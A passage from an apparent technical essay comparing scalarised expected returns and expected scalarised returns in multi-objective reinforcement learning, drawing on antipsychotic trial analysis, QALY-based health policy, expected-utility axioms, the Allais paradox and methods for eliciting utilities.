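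Lizotte and colleagues show, for each drug, the range of weights that would make it the best choice, rather than asking a patient for a value of δ and returning one drug. Doctor and patient can then also see when a small change in the patient's preferences would change the recommendation. A poster on the same project, Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy's *Efficient RL with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Clinical Trial Analysis*, gives the example of recommending treatment 9 to a patient who would give up as many as seven points of symptom reduction for one point of improved functioning.

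The utility here is a weighted sum of percentiles, so SER and ESR agree on the percentiles for any given weights. The researchers converted each patient's final symptom score and body mass index into percentiles of the distribution at the start of the study. This conversion is nonlinear because a gain of five points of body mass index moves a patient past many more people in the crowded middle of the distribution than at the top. The researchers converted each patient's results before averaging, so their method follows ESR in terms of the original measurements.

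### What weighted sums leave out

A weighted sum fixes an exchange rate between the objectives. At δ = 0.5, one percentile of body weight is worth one percentile of symptoms, and at δ = 0.75 it is worth three. The rate is the same whether a patient's symptoms are mild or severe. Lizotte and colleagues mention nonlinear preferences, but say they would be much harder to compute with and interpret.

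The restriction matters when somebody uses the results to rule out treatments. The 2012 paper suggests that a list of treatments that are never best, for any patient or any weights, would help in drawing up a formulary, the list of drugs that a health service makes available. Suppose a service has three treatments with no randomness in their outcomes, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), where the first number is relief. With a weight w on relief, the first treatment's weighted score is 10w and the second's is 10(1 − w), so at least one of them always scores 5 or more. The third always scores 4, so the service would drop it. But for a patient whose utility is the lower of the two scores, the third treatment is worth 4 and the others are worth 0.

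A weighted sum never selects (4, 4) because a coin toss between the other two treatments gives (5, 5) on average, which is better on both objectives. Rejecting (4, 4) for this reason makes sense only if a coin toss between two bad outcomes is as good for a patient as the average of the two.

### The objection to mixture policies

In their survey, Roijers and colleagues use this drug-trial work as their example of an application where mixture policies are inappropriate. Such a policy might give one patient a drug with a lot of relief and a lot of side effects, and the next patient one with little of either. The averages could look excellent, while each patient would probably regard their own treatment as undesirable. Elsewhere the survey says that deciding a patient's treatment by tossing a coin may be inappropriate, and gives this as a case where randomised policies could even be unethical.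 Hayes and colleagues also expect that patients would object to a random choice of medicines. (Random assignment in a trial is a different matter, because the aim is to find out which drug works.)

Allowing only deterministic policies removes the coin toss but does not solve the problem, because patients also respond differently to the same drug. Suppose everybody receives treatment A, and half of them get (10, 0) and half (0, 10) because of differences in metabolism that no test can detect. The policy is deterministic, but its SER is still 5.

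Switching to ESR deals with both sources of randomness. The ESR of a mixture policy is the average of the ESRs of the policies it mixes, weighted by how often it picks each one, so it can't exceed the highest of them. Randomising between policies therefore has no advantage under ESR. ESR also accounts for the variation in patients' responses.

### What the policy has to know about the patient

Under a nonlinear utility, the right treatment can also depend on what has already happened to the patient. Roijers and colleagues developed an ESR method called expected utility policy gradient that accounts for this. After each episode, it adjusts the policy according to the utility of the whole return, including rewards from before the decision in question. It also gives the policy the rewards collected so far as an input.

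A drug that is fine for other patients with the same symptoms may be wrong for a patient who has already put on a lot of weight on the first drug, if a further gain would take them past a limit they care about. The CATIE analysis describes patients at the second phase by their symptoms, a movement disorder that antipsychotics can cause, recent hospitalisation and the type of clinic, but not by their weight. Leaving out weight does little harm with a weighted sum, as long as each drug adds about the same weight percentile for everyone. For a patient with a limit, the designer would have to add current weight to the description.

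Roijers and colleagues open their paper with the example of medical treatment, but they tested the method on their problem of gathering fish and wood for a feast, and on a randomly generated environment with 100 states. Policies with access to past rewards did much better than those without it on the gathering problem, but access made little difference to the final result in the random environment. How much it would improve a medical policy is an open question, and probably depends on how sharply the patient's utility changes at particular levels of weight or symptoms.

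### The patient and the institution as judges

So far the patient has judged the outcome. Hospitals and health agencies also judge treatment policies, but they look at many patients at once, and for some objectives they should use SER. A hospital pays for drugs out of one budget, so one patient's low drug costs offset another's high ones. The same goes for nursing hours over a year, as long as demand never exceeds capacity.

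For health itself, however, agencies such as NICE, which advises the health service in England, usually compare treatments by their cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY). A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in poorer health as a fraction of one. The agencies estimate the QALYs patients would gain from each treatment and compare the averages.

This is ESR, though it looks like SER, because the agency calculates each patient's QALYs before averaging. After a hypothetical treatment, half the patients live for ten years at a quality of 0.4, and the other half for two years at a quality of 0.9. They get 4 and 1.8 QALYs respectively, an average of 2.9. SER would apply the formula to the average outcome, six years at a quality of 0.65, and give 3.9. The agency uses 2.9, the ESR for a utility of years times quality.

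The agency and the patient can still disagree, because the agency treats every QALY as equally valuable. Suppose one treatment gives a quality of life of 0.66 for certain, and another gives 0.36 or 1 with equal chance, for the same number of years. The second has a higher average quality, 0.68, so the agency prefers it. A patient whose utility is the square root of quality prefers the first, because its average utility is 0.81 and the second's is 0.80. Both apply ESR, but the agency's utility function is linear and the patient's is curved.

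One defence of the agency's position is that it should be risk-neutral because it serves so many people. Arrow and Lind's *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* (1970) is the classic source for this kind of argument. When a government spreads the cost of an uncertain project over millions of taxpayers, the risk to each is negligible. But Arrow and Lind pointed out that the argument fails when the risks fall on particular individuals. It therefore applies to the drug bill, which taxpayers share, but not to the side effects, which fall on individual patients.

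Some health economists have therefore proposed counting attitudes to risk. In *Health Technology Assessment with Risk Aversion in Health* (2020), Lakdawalla and Phelps assume that gains in quality of life have diminishing returns rather than constant value. An improvement is then worth more to somebody who is severely ill, and a treatment's value depends on how much its results vary. They also show that the ordinary QALY no longer works as a single measure of health when people are averse to risk, and derive an adjusted version. NICE has given extra weight to QALYs for severe conditions since 2022, but this weight depends on how much health patients stand to lose without the new treatment, not on how widely the treatment's results vary.

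Risk aversion is not a safe assumption either. In *How Cancer Patients Value Hope*, Lakdawalla, Romley and colleagues (2012) asked cancer patients to choose between treatments with similar average survival, one with a predictable result and the other with a wider spread and some chance of a much longer life. About 77% preferred the wider spread. Their decision is closer to the choice between C and D than to the one between A and B, and an agency that applied the same concave function to every patient would rank the two treatments in the opposite order from these patients.

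The agency has good reason to be cautious about which utility function it imposes on everybody. In the example with the two qualities of life, funding only the certain treatment gives up 0.2 QALYs per patient over ten years, or 200 QALYs for every thousand patients, and the patients who lose them may not share the square-root utility. This loss does not justify averaging outcomes before applying the function. If the agency can fund both treatments, it can leave the choice to patient and doctor.

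### Do doctors judge groups differently from individuals?

Whether people pool outcomes across patients is partly an empirical question. Redelmeier and Tversky (1990), in *Discrepancy between Medical Decisions for Individual Patients and for Groups*, had some doctors read clinical cases about one patient and others read the same cases about a group of comparable patients. In one case, the doctor could recommend an extra blood test, at the patient's expense, that might reveal a rare but treatable condition. About 30% of the doctors who read about an individual recommended the test, compared with about 17% of those who read about a group.

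The costs and benefits for each patient are the same in both versions, so a doctor who maximises the average of patients' utilities should give the same answer to both. The answers differ in the direction one would expect if doctors pooled the group's outcomes, because a rare illness is a disaster for the person who has it but barely changes the average. The wording may also have affected doctors in other ways, such as by making them think of the total bill when they read about a group, or of having to explain a missed diagnosis when they read about a single patient. The experiment shows that the description affects doctors' answers, but it doesn't isolate pooling as the cause.

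People often refuse a favourable bet once but accept a series of them, as Samuelson's colleague did. If doctors thought of patients in the same way, they should be more willing to use a risky treatment on a group than on one patient. DeKay, Hershey and colleagues (2006) tested this more directly in *Are Medical Treatments for Individuals and Groups like Single-Play and Multiple-Play Gambles?*, which asked 69 resident physicians and medical students and 99 undergraduates to rank nine flu shots and the option of no shot. Each participant decided for either one patient or a group of 1,000, and saw the risks as either probabilities or frequencies.

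Whether participants decided for one patient or 1,000 had no significant effect on how they ranked the option of no shot. Those who decided for 1,000 patients and saw frequencies ranked it particularly low, but the interaction fell short of significance. The undergraduates also expected treatment to be more attractive for a group, but the rankings did not bear this out. With about 42 participants in each of the four versions, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference, but it is evidence against a large one, such as often appears with money.

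DeKay and Kim's *When Things Don't Add Up* (2005) offers the explanation that repetition makes a gamble more attractive when people see its outcomes as fungible, meaning that a gain in one play can make up for a loss in another. Money won on one bet, for example, can cover money lost on the next. Their results supported this, as the effect of repetition depended on whether participants regarded the outcomes as interchangeable. Health outcomes for different patients are a natural example of outcomes that are not fungible. The survey by Roijers and colleagues stated the same condition, accumulation across episodes, as an intuition, whereas DeKay and Kim based it on people's judgments.

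The participants in these experiments mostly made hypothetical decisions on behalf of others, so the results apply more to doctors and planners than to patients choosing for themselves. The case for using ESR for an individual patient doesn't depend on these results, because other people's recoveries don't enter the patient's return. But the results suggest that a designer whose user is a hospital or an agency should be careful how they ask about preferences. A manager who sees only a policy's average relief and average side effects for 1,000 patients can't tell treatment A from one that gives everybody (5, 5), so the designer should show the manager how many patients get each combination of outcomes.

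## The argument for the per-episode criterion from expected-utility axioms

A designer can choose between SER and ESR by asking who judges the results and how many episodes they average. Expected-utility theory seems to give a more direct answer, because it implies that a rational user maximises an average of utilities, and ESR is such an average. Hayes, Reymond and colleagues (2022) argue informally along these lines in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, a government planning an offshore wind farm will build it only once, so it should consider every possible result and its probability. The axioms of expected-utility theory make this argument formal, and the formal version also rules out SER for most nonlinear utilities.

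### The axioms and the theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), considered a user who chooses between lotteries. In its modern form, their theory places four requirements on the user's preferences:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the user prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a user who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and likewise for indifference.
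- Continuity: if the user prefers A to B and B to C, then a gamble between A and C is better than B when the chance of A is high enough, and worse than B when it is low enough.
- Independence: if the user prefers A to B, they also prefer a mix of A and C to a mix of B and C in the same proportion, whatever C is.

The usual argument for independence is that C matters only if it occurs, and if it does, the choice between A and B makes no difference.

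The theorem concerns lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. A user's preferences meet all four requirements if and only if there is a utility function u on the outcomes such that the user always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

The proof explains where the averaging comes from. Let B be the best outcome and W the worst. By continuity, for every outcome x there is a probability at which the user is indifferent between x for certain and a gamble that gives B with that probability and W otherwise. Call this probability u(x). By independence, we can replace each outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble, and the user will not mind. Suppose a lottery gives x or y with equal chance, where u(x) = 0.6 and u(y) = 0.2. After the replacement, it gives B with probability 0.4 and W otherwise. Every lottery reduces in this way to a chance of getting B, and that chance is the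 lottery's expected utility. (Any other utility function that fits the same preferences differs only in its scale and zero point.)

### From the theorem to ESR

Now let the outcome be the vector return G of one episode. Each policy gives the user a lottery over vector returns, and the expected utility of that lottery is E[u(G)], which is ESR. A user who meets the four requirements therefore ranks policies by ESR for some utility function u.

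This step assumes that the user cares only about the episode's totals, not how they came about. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) avoids this assumption by applying the theorem to trajectories, the complete sequences of states and actions. The axioms then give a utility for each trajectory, but they don't imply that this utility is a sum of step rewards. The paper cites three others that derive such a sum, but all three need further axioms and a discount factor that can vary from step to step.

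The designer also needs the right u. Suppose the designer knows only how the user ranks outcomes that are certain, and this ranking follows the product x₁ · x₂. The square root of the product gives the same ranking. But with the product as u, an even chance of (4, 4) or (0, 0) has a higher ESR than a certain (2.5, 2.5), 8 against 6.25. With the square root, the certain outcome has the higher ESR, 2.5 against 2. The theorem guarantees that some utility function fits the user's choices between lotteries, but it may not be the one the designer chose. SER avoids this problem because it depends only on the ranking of certain outcomes. The average of the gamble is (2, 2), which is worse than (2.5, 2.5) under both functions.

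### Why SER conflicts with the axioms

Suppose a user ranks lotteries by SER with a utility function u, and suppose this ranking also satisfies the four axioms. By the theorem, there is a function v such that the user ranks lotteries by E[v(G)]. But SER gives every lottery the same score as its average outcome received for certain, since both have the same average. The user is therefore indifferent between the two, and v must give them the same expected utility. For a lottery that gives x with probability p and y otherwise, this means

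v(px + (1 − p)y) = p v(x) + (1 − p) v(y)

for all x, y and p. Only affine functions have this property, i.e. a weighted sum of the objectives plus a constant. The user must then be ranking policies by a weighted sum of their average returns. SER therefore satisfies the axioms only if it ranks policies exactly as a linear utility would.

The proof treats the average outcome as an outcome, but a finite list of outcomes may not contain it. The conclusion still holds, because any two lotteries with the same average must have the same expected v, and this is enough to make v equal a weighted sum plus a constant on every outcome in the list.

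An SER user can satisfy the axioms with a nonlinear u. For example, if returns are never negative and u = (x₁ + x₂)², the user ranks policies by the average of x₁ + x₂, because squaring preserves the order of nonnegative numbers. The utility function that the theorem gives for this user is x₁ + x₂, not u. The product of the objectives, their minimum and the sum of their logarithms don't reduce to a weighted sum, so an SER user with one of these utilities must violate an axiom.

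That axiom is independence. SER scores are numbers, so completeness and transitivity hold, and continuity holds if u is continuous. In the four-state example, an SER user with the product utility prefers a certain (1, 1) to a certain (3, 0) or a certain (0, 3), by 1 to 0 each time. Independence then requires them to prefer (1, 1) to a coin flip between the other two, because moving half the probability of (1, 1) to (3, 0) makes the lottery worse, and moving the other half to (0, 3) makes it worse again. But the coin flip scores 2.25 under SER, so the user prefers it to (1, 1), even though they like both of its possible results less.

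### Wanting to flip again

Suppose this user flips the coin, gets (3, 0), and can then give the result back and flip again. Keeping (3, 0) scores 0 and another flip scores 2.25, so the user flips again. The next result also scores 0, whichever way the coin lands, so the user makes the same choice. They do so even if each further flip takes away 10% of whatever they hold. After ten such flips they have about 1.05 units of one objective and none of the other, and they still want to flip.

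An ESR user with the same utility function has no reason to pay, because (3, 0), (0, 3) and a flip between them all score 0. ESR users may still change their behaviour in the middle of an episode. Hayes, Reymond and colleagues describe investment bankers before the 2008 crash who kept their salary whatever happened but got a bonus only if their investments did well. After a loss, the only way to get a bonus was to take more and more risk. But taking more risk after a loss was already part of their best plan at the outset, so they don't regret that plan, whereas the coin flipper regrets planning to flip only once because they then didn't want to stop.

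Mark Machina defended a preference of this kind in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice Under Uncertainty* (1989). In his example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather flip a coin than choose. Abigail wins, and Benjamin asks for another flip. The mother refuses because he has had his fair chance. Her preference for the coin doesn't lead to endless flipping, because she takes past chances into account.

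If the two objectives are the rewards of two people, there is the same motive for using SER with a product utility. SER favours policies that give both people good expected rewards, while ESR favours policies that give both people good rewards in the same episode. A designer who allocates something indivisible, such as a single donated organ, may well care about each person's chance of receiving it. Machina's defence is much less plausible when both objectives belong to one person, because a patient with unbearable side effects gets little comfort from having had a fair chance of avoiding them.

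A defender of expected utility can answer that the mother does not violate independence, because "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets the treat because her mother chose her" are different outcomes, and she prefers the first. The dispute is then about what counts as an outcome.

### What counts as an outcome

The main reply for SER is that the axioms apply to any set of outcomes, and the argument for ESR assumed that the outcome is the return of one episode. Suppose the user instead cares about the average return over a deployment of N episodes. Each policy then gives a lottery over possible averages, and by the same theorem a rational user maximises the expected utility of the average, which is the N-episode criterion. This criterion approaches SER as N grows if the episodes are independent, so for this user SER approximates expected utility and ESR is the wrong criterion.

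The conflict with independence disappears too. Independence restricts choices between gambles, but over very many independent episodes, every policy gives the user a nearly certain average outcome.

This reply depends on the episodes being independent. If a single coin toss determines the outcome of every episode in the deployment, the user's average never approaches the expected outcome, but SER scores the policy as if it did.

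The usual rule, which Hayes (2023) also follows in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning for the expected scalarised returns*, is to choose SER when a policy will be used repeatedly and ESR when it will be used once. This is a claim about the unit of outcome to which utility should be applied. Hayes, Reymond and colleagues add that only executions after training count as uses. An algorithm may run a treatment policy thousands of times in a simulator, but the patient goes through the treatment once.

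The reply goes too far if it lets users describe outcomes however they like, because they could then make almost any choice consistent with the axioms. The philosopher John Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), proposed a restriction: we should treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. A mining company passes this test when it treats a year's output as the outcome, because it can combine ore from different weeks and has good reason to prefer a balanced year. A hospital that treats its patients' average health as the outcome has a weaker case. Two groups of patients can have the same average health while one contains far more people in a terrible state, and the hospital seems to have reason to prefer the other group's results.

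### Objections to the independence axiom

Another way to resist the argument for ESR is to reject independence. The best-known objection comes from the economist Maurice Allais, who published it in 1953. In a common version, a person draws one of 100 numbered tickets and has to choose between A and B, and then, separately, between C and D:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
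| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A over B, because they don't want to risk a certain million, and D over C, because both will probably pay nothing and D's prize is far larger. But A and B differ only on tickets 1 to 11, as do C and D, and on those tickets A is identical to C and B to D. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D. No utility function gives A a higher expected utility than B and also gives D a higher expected utility than C.

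Kahneman and Tversky reported a similar pattern in *Prospect Theory* (1979), with smaller sums. When 72 people chose between a certain 2,400 Israeli pounds and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, 82% took the certain sum. When Kahneman and Tversky removed a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, 83% chose the remaining 33% chance of 2,500.

These experiments show what people choose, which may differ from what they ought to choose. The statistician Leonard Savage, who defended expected utility, admitted he had first chosen A and D himself. After arranging the options by ticket, as in the table, he decided he had made a mistake and switched from D to C. A designer can show users the same table. If a user understands it and still wants A and D, no choice of u will make ESR fit their preferences.

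The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that such a user can be fully rational. Under expected utility, a result's weight is its probability. Buchak thinks people may reasonably give extra weight to the worse results, and that how much extra is up to them. In her theory, a lottery with two possible utilities, a and a higher b, where b has probability p, is worth

a + r(p)(b − a)

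The function r describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the person is cautious, and a one-half chance of improving from a to b counts for only a quarter of that improvement. For lotteries with more results, the formula adds a similar term for each further improvement. If r(p) = p² and utility is the square root of the money in millions, A is worth 1 and B about 0.99, while C is worth 0.012 and D 0.022, so this person chooses A over B and D over C.

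But neither objection supports SER. With a single objective and a utility that rises with money, an SER user always takes the higher average. B averages $1.39 million and A $1 million, so this user chooses B, contrary to Allais's pattern. In the four-state example, both results of action 1 have utility 0, so Buchak's formula gives action 1 a value of 0 for every r, and it gives action 2 a value of 1. Like ESR, her formula applies the utility function to each result before combining them, and it differs from ESR only in how it combines them. An SER user who picks action 1 prefers a gamble to a certain outcome that is better than everything the gamble can produce. People can reject independence for Allais's or Buchak's reasons and still find this unacceptable.

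### Users who value variety

Some users care about the mix of results across episodes. A laboratory searching for drug molecules may have several equally promising candidates, and it would rather see all of them than the same one every time. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) show in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* that ESR can't express this preference. Suppose there are several equally good answers, and each has its own objective, which is 1 for that answer and 0 for any other. The utility function has to give each of these answers the same value, so ESR is that value times the probability of giving a good answer. A policy that always gives the same good answer therefore scores as highly as one that spreads evenly over all of them.

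This limitation follows from independence. As with the random choice of medicines, a mixture of answers can't score higher under ESR than its best answer. A user who strictly prefers the mixture violates independence, at least if the outcome is a single answer.

SER does express the preference in this example. If the policy gives the two good answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, the average return is (p, 1 − p), and the product utility p(1 − p) is highest at p = 1/2. GX-Chen and colleagues object instead that SER uses only the averages of the rewards, and that the simplest way to estimate from samples how to improve the policy is biased, because it applies a nonlinear function to noisy estimates of those averages.

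GX-Chen and colleagues propose a criterion that draws n answers from the policy, picks one objective at random, and takes the highest reward among the answers on that objective. Suppose n = 2 and there are two good answers, one for each of two objectives. A policy that always gives the same answer scores 0.5, because it fails whenever the other objective is picked. An 80–20 mixture scores 0.66, and an even mixture scores 0.75 and is the only optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the even mixture is also the only optimum for any number of equally likely objectives of this type and any n of at least 2. If n is much larger than the number of answers, the score hardly changes near the optimum, which slows learning.

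They point out that the expected best of n rewards is the expected utility of a batch of n answers, not of a single reward. In this example, a batch gets credit for the share of the objectives that at least one of its answers satisfies. That share is a function of the batch's average return, so the criterion is a case of the N-episode criterion with N = n. The user who values variety satisfies the axioms if the outcome is taken to be the batch.

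A policy that remembers its last answer and gives the other one next would produce more variety than random answers. In the example with two answers, it would score 1, while the even mixture scores 0.75. GX-Chen and colleagues rule out such policies by drawing the answers independently, which is easy to do in parallel. They mention a concurrent method that generates the answers in sequence, so that later ones can depend on earlier ones, but it needs long outputs in a fixed format.

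They also tested their criterion on a language model that solved mathematics problems. Each of four objectives rewarded correct answers in a particular length range. Standard training produced answers mostly between 400 and 1,600 characters long, while training with their criterion produced answers in all four ranges with equal accuracy. Both the theory and the tests deal with single choices that earn an immediate reward, so the results don't yet cover policies that act over many steps.

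### What each criterion can express

The proof that SER conflicts with the axioms assumes a user who can compare all lotteries, including those that no available policy produces. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a related result for the policies of a given environment. If a ranking of policies depends only on the average returns, as it does under SER, a single reward for each step can produce the same ranking only if the ranking follows a weighted sum of the objectives. Apart from degenerate cases, no such reward exists for a user who maximises the worse of two averages, counts how many averages reach a threshold, or ranks the objectives in strict order of priority.

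They compare the result to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If a group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Here the objectives take the place of the members.

The result requires the single reward to reproduce the ranking of all policies, whereas a designer may only need the right policy to rank first. Skalse and Abate note that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some single reward. Their theorem also concerns a reward for each step, which is narrower than the utility of a whole episode. It therefore excludes fewer objectives than the proof about SER does, but it needs only the lotteries that actual policies produce.

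Skalse and Abate also prove that, if the discount factor is at least 0.5, a reward can't be replaced with another whose total for each episode is a nonlinear function of the original total, such as its logarithm. If two rewards rank all trajectories in the same way, one total is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. An ESR objective with a nonlinear utility therefore can't in general be turned into a reward for each step, and RSR, which applies the utility at each step, is not a substitute.

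The theorem covers all conceivable trajectories, including those that the environment makes impossible, and assumes a fixed set of states. A designer can avoid its conclusion by adding the rewards collected so far to the state. Without discounting, the scalar reward at each step can then be the resulting increase in utility. These scalar rewards add up to the utility of the whole episode, apart from a constant, so an ordinary single-objective method can maximise ESR, although the larger set of states may slow learning.

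Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying an objective, including one with the form of ESR and one with the form of SER. By their definition, one way can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They find that SER can express everything that ESR can, as well as some objectives that ESR can't. For instance, a user may want a particular trajectory to occur with a probability of at least one half and not care about any further increase. The user is indifferent between probabilities of 0.5 and 1, but if we mix each equally with certain failure, the probabilities become 0.25 and 0.5, and the user prefers the second. This violates independence, so ESR can't express the objective. Subramani and colleagues leave open whether such objectives are reasonable.

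The support that the result seems to give SER depends on which rewards are averaged. The proof gives SER a separate reward for every transition, meaning each combination of state, action and next state. For policies that depend only on the current state, the averages of all these rewards determine the full distribution of trajectories. In the four-state example, the designer could replace the two objectives with three that record whether the episode ended in B, C or D. The averages are then the three probabilities, and a weighted sum with weights 0, 0 and 1 reproduces ESR with the product utility. With the original two objectives, SER can't distinguish action 1 from a guaranteed (1.5, 1.5). The theorem therefore doesn't help a designer who averages only power and wear, or only relief and side effects. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that so many rewards may be impractical, and suggest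 repeating the analysis with a limit on their number.

The restriction to policies without memory is just as important. Suppose somebody can spend each of two hours gathering either fish or wood. One policy tosses a coin and does the same task for both hours. The other tosses a coin to choose the first task and does the other task in the second hour. Both policies choose fish half of the time in each hour. If the state contains only the hour, every single-step reward has the same average under both policies, so SER gives them the same score however many rewards the designer adds. ESR with the product utility gives 0 to the first policy and 1 to the second. Subramani and colleagues note that some of their results fail for policies with memory, and a good ESR policy often needs to remember what it has collected. Adding the collected rewards to the state solves this problem too, because the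 two policies then visit different states.

Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez (2024), in *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, study which preferences a utility function can represent and when an optimal policy is guaranteed to exist. Under SER, a jump in the utility function can leave the user without a best policy. Suppose the available policies give (3, 0) with probability p and (0, 3) otherwise, and the user wants as much as possible of the second objective, provided that the average of the first is strictly above 1. Any p above one third meets the condition, and lowering p towards one third increases the average of the second objective, but at exactly one third the condition fails. If the user accepts an average of exactly 1, the best p is one third. A continuous utility function avoids the problem in environments with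 finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below one. In these environments the achievable averages form a closed and bounded set, and a continuous function reaches its maximum on such a set.

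## Eliciting a utility function that fits the criterion

Both criteria require a utility function, which the designer usually has to infer from the user's answers to questions. SER needs less information from those answers than ESR does. A formula that fully describes what a user wants under SER can, under ESR, also imply an attitude to risk that the user was never asked about.

### What each criterion takes from the formula

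Suppose option a gives (3, 3) or (1, 1) with equal chance, and option b always gives (1.9, 1.9). The designer is considering three formulas for u: the product xy, its square root and its logarithm. All three rank guaranteed outcomes in the same order, because each increases with the product.

| Utility | SER of a | SER of b | ESR of a | ESR of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xy | 4 | 3.61 | 5 | 3.61 |
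| √(xy) | 2 | 1.9 | 2 | 1.9 |
| log(xy) | 1.39 | 1.28 | 1.10 | 1.28 |

SER prefers a whichever formula the designer picks. ESR prefers a under the product and the square root, but b under the logarithm.

SER applies u only to each policy's average outcome, so any increasing transformation of u leaves its choice unchanged. ESR averages u over episodes, so multiplying u by a positive constant k and adding any constant c preserves every comparison, because E[ku + c] = k E[u] + c. Any other increasing transformation stretches some parts of the scale more than others, which reverses the order of some pair of lotteries.

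Designers sometimes take the logarithm of a score to stop large values from dominating training. Under SER this doesn't change which policy is best. Under ESR it implies that the user is indifferent between keeping the present result and an even chance of doubling or halving the product. The N-episode criterion averages utilities too, so it is also sensitive to the formula, but less as N grows. A user who averages three episodes already prefers a under all three formulas.

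Under SER, a strictly increasing transformation of the final score does not change which policy is chosen, but transforming the individual objectives can change it. If the utility is x + y, then (9, 1) beats (4, 4) by 10 to 8. If the designer takes the logarithm of each objective before adding, (4, 4) wins.

### Value functions and utility functions

In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), the standard text in decision analysis, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa distinguish a value function, which ranks outcomes that are certain, from a utility function, whose expected value ranks lotteries. Abbas explains in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* (2010) that a value function is enough unless an alternative could lead to several outcomes, in which case a utility function is necessary.

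A utility function must also rank the certain outcomes correctly, so we can write it as u = f(v), where v is a value function and f is an increasing function that expresses the user's attitude to risk. *Utility transversality* (2005) calls this the value-based approach, in which the analyst first settles the trade-offs between objectives and then assigns a utility function over value. In the example, v is the product and f is the identity, the square root or the logarithm. An SER designer needs only v, but an ESR designer also needs f, which can't be found by asking about certain outcomes.

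A designer could easily mistake a third kind of function for a utility function. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (Dyer and Sarin, 1979) develops a theory of value functions that also record strength of preference, e.g. that a user gains more from moving from x to y than from y to z. These functions have a definite curvature, but analysts elicit them with questions that involve no risk. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) presents the issue as a dialogue. Smith asks why an analyst who adds up separate scores for each objective should have to mention strength of preference, and Dyer answers that scoring the objectives separately, without asking about trade-offs between them, already assumes it.

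A designer who asks patients to rate relief and tolerability separately, and then adds the ratings, may get a good measure of how much patients value each improvement. But using that sum under ESR assumes that strength of preference and attitude to risk coincide. Klimack, Kloeber and colleagues (2015), in *An Empirical Examination of Multiple Objective Risk Attitudes*, tested this in an experiment on a non-monetary decision and found that value and utility were not equivalent. Of the five families of functions they tried for f, an S-shaped curve fitted best. An S-shaped f describes people who are risk-seeking at low values and risk-averse at high ones, a pattern that neither a square root nor a logarithm can reproduce.

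### How health economists measure the same state in three ways

Health economics shows how far the answers can differ in practice, because researchers have measured the same states of health with and without risk. Their scores run from 0 for death to 1 for full health. Morimoto and Fukui (2007), in *Utilities Measured by Rating Scale, Time Trade-off, and Standard Gamble*, reviewed 164 articles with 993 such measurements, and describe the three main methods:

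- Rating scale: the person marks a point on a line between death and full health.
- Time trade-off: the person chooses between a period in the state and a shorter period in full health. In the interviews for *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers*, the longer period was 10 years, and the interviewer varied the shorter one, t, until the person was indifferent. The score is t/10.
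- Standard gamble: the person chooses between the state for certain and a gamble that gives full health with probability p and death otherwise. The interviewer varies p until the person is indifferent, and that p is the score.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern used the standard gamble to define utility, so it is the natural method for ESR. The rating scale measures strength of preference and involves no risk. The time trade-off also involves no risk, but its scores depend partly on how people feel about the distant future, since someone who cares little about their last few years will readily give them up.

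Morimoto and Fukui found a strong tendency for the rating scale to give the lowest scores and the standard gamble the highest. These are some of the averages they list:

| State of health | Who judged it | Rating scale | Time trade-off | Standard gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate angina | Healthy volunteers | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Severe angina | Healthy volunteers | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
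| Leg pain from narrowed arteries | Patients who had it | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Partial weakness after a stroke | Patients with other illnesses | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

For both kinds of angina, the standard gamble score is close to the cube root of the rating, so f is far from linear here. Suppose an operation has an 80% chance of curing moderate angina and otherwise kills the patient. Under ESR, the operation has the higher expected utility if the designer uses the ratings as utilities (0.80 to 0.72), but living with the angina does if the designer uses the standard gamble scores (0.90 to 0.80). The two sets of utilities lead to different choices whenever the chance of a cure is between 72% and 90%.

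Later studies found the same order. In *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma*, patients with cancer of the oesophagus gave every state of health a lower score on the rating scale than in the standard gamble. *Evaluation of Preference and Utility Measures for Transoral Thyroidectomy* reports the same for every scenario in its study of thyroid surgery, but concludes that the two methods are comparable for decision-making. They may be comparable when all the alternatives are about equally risky, but they are not for the angina operation.

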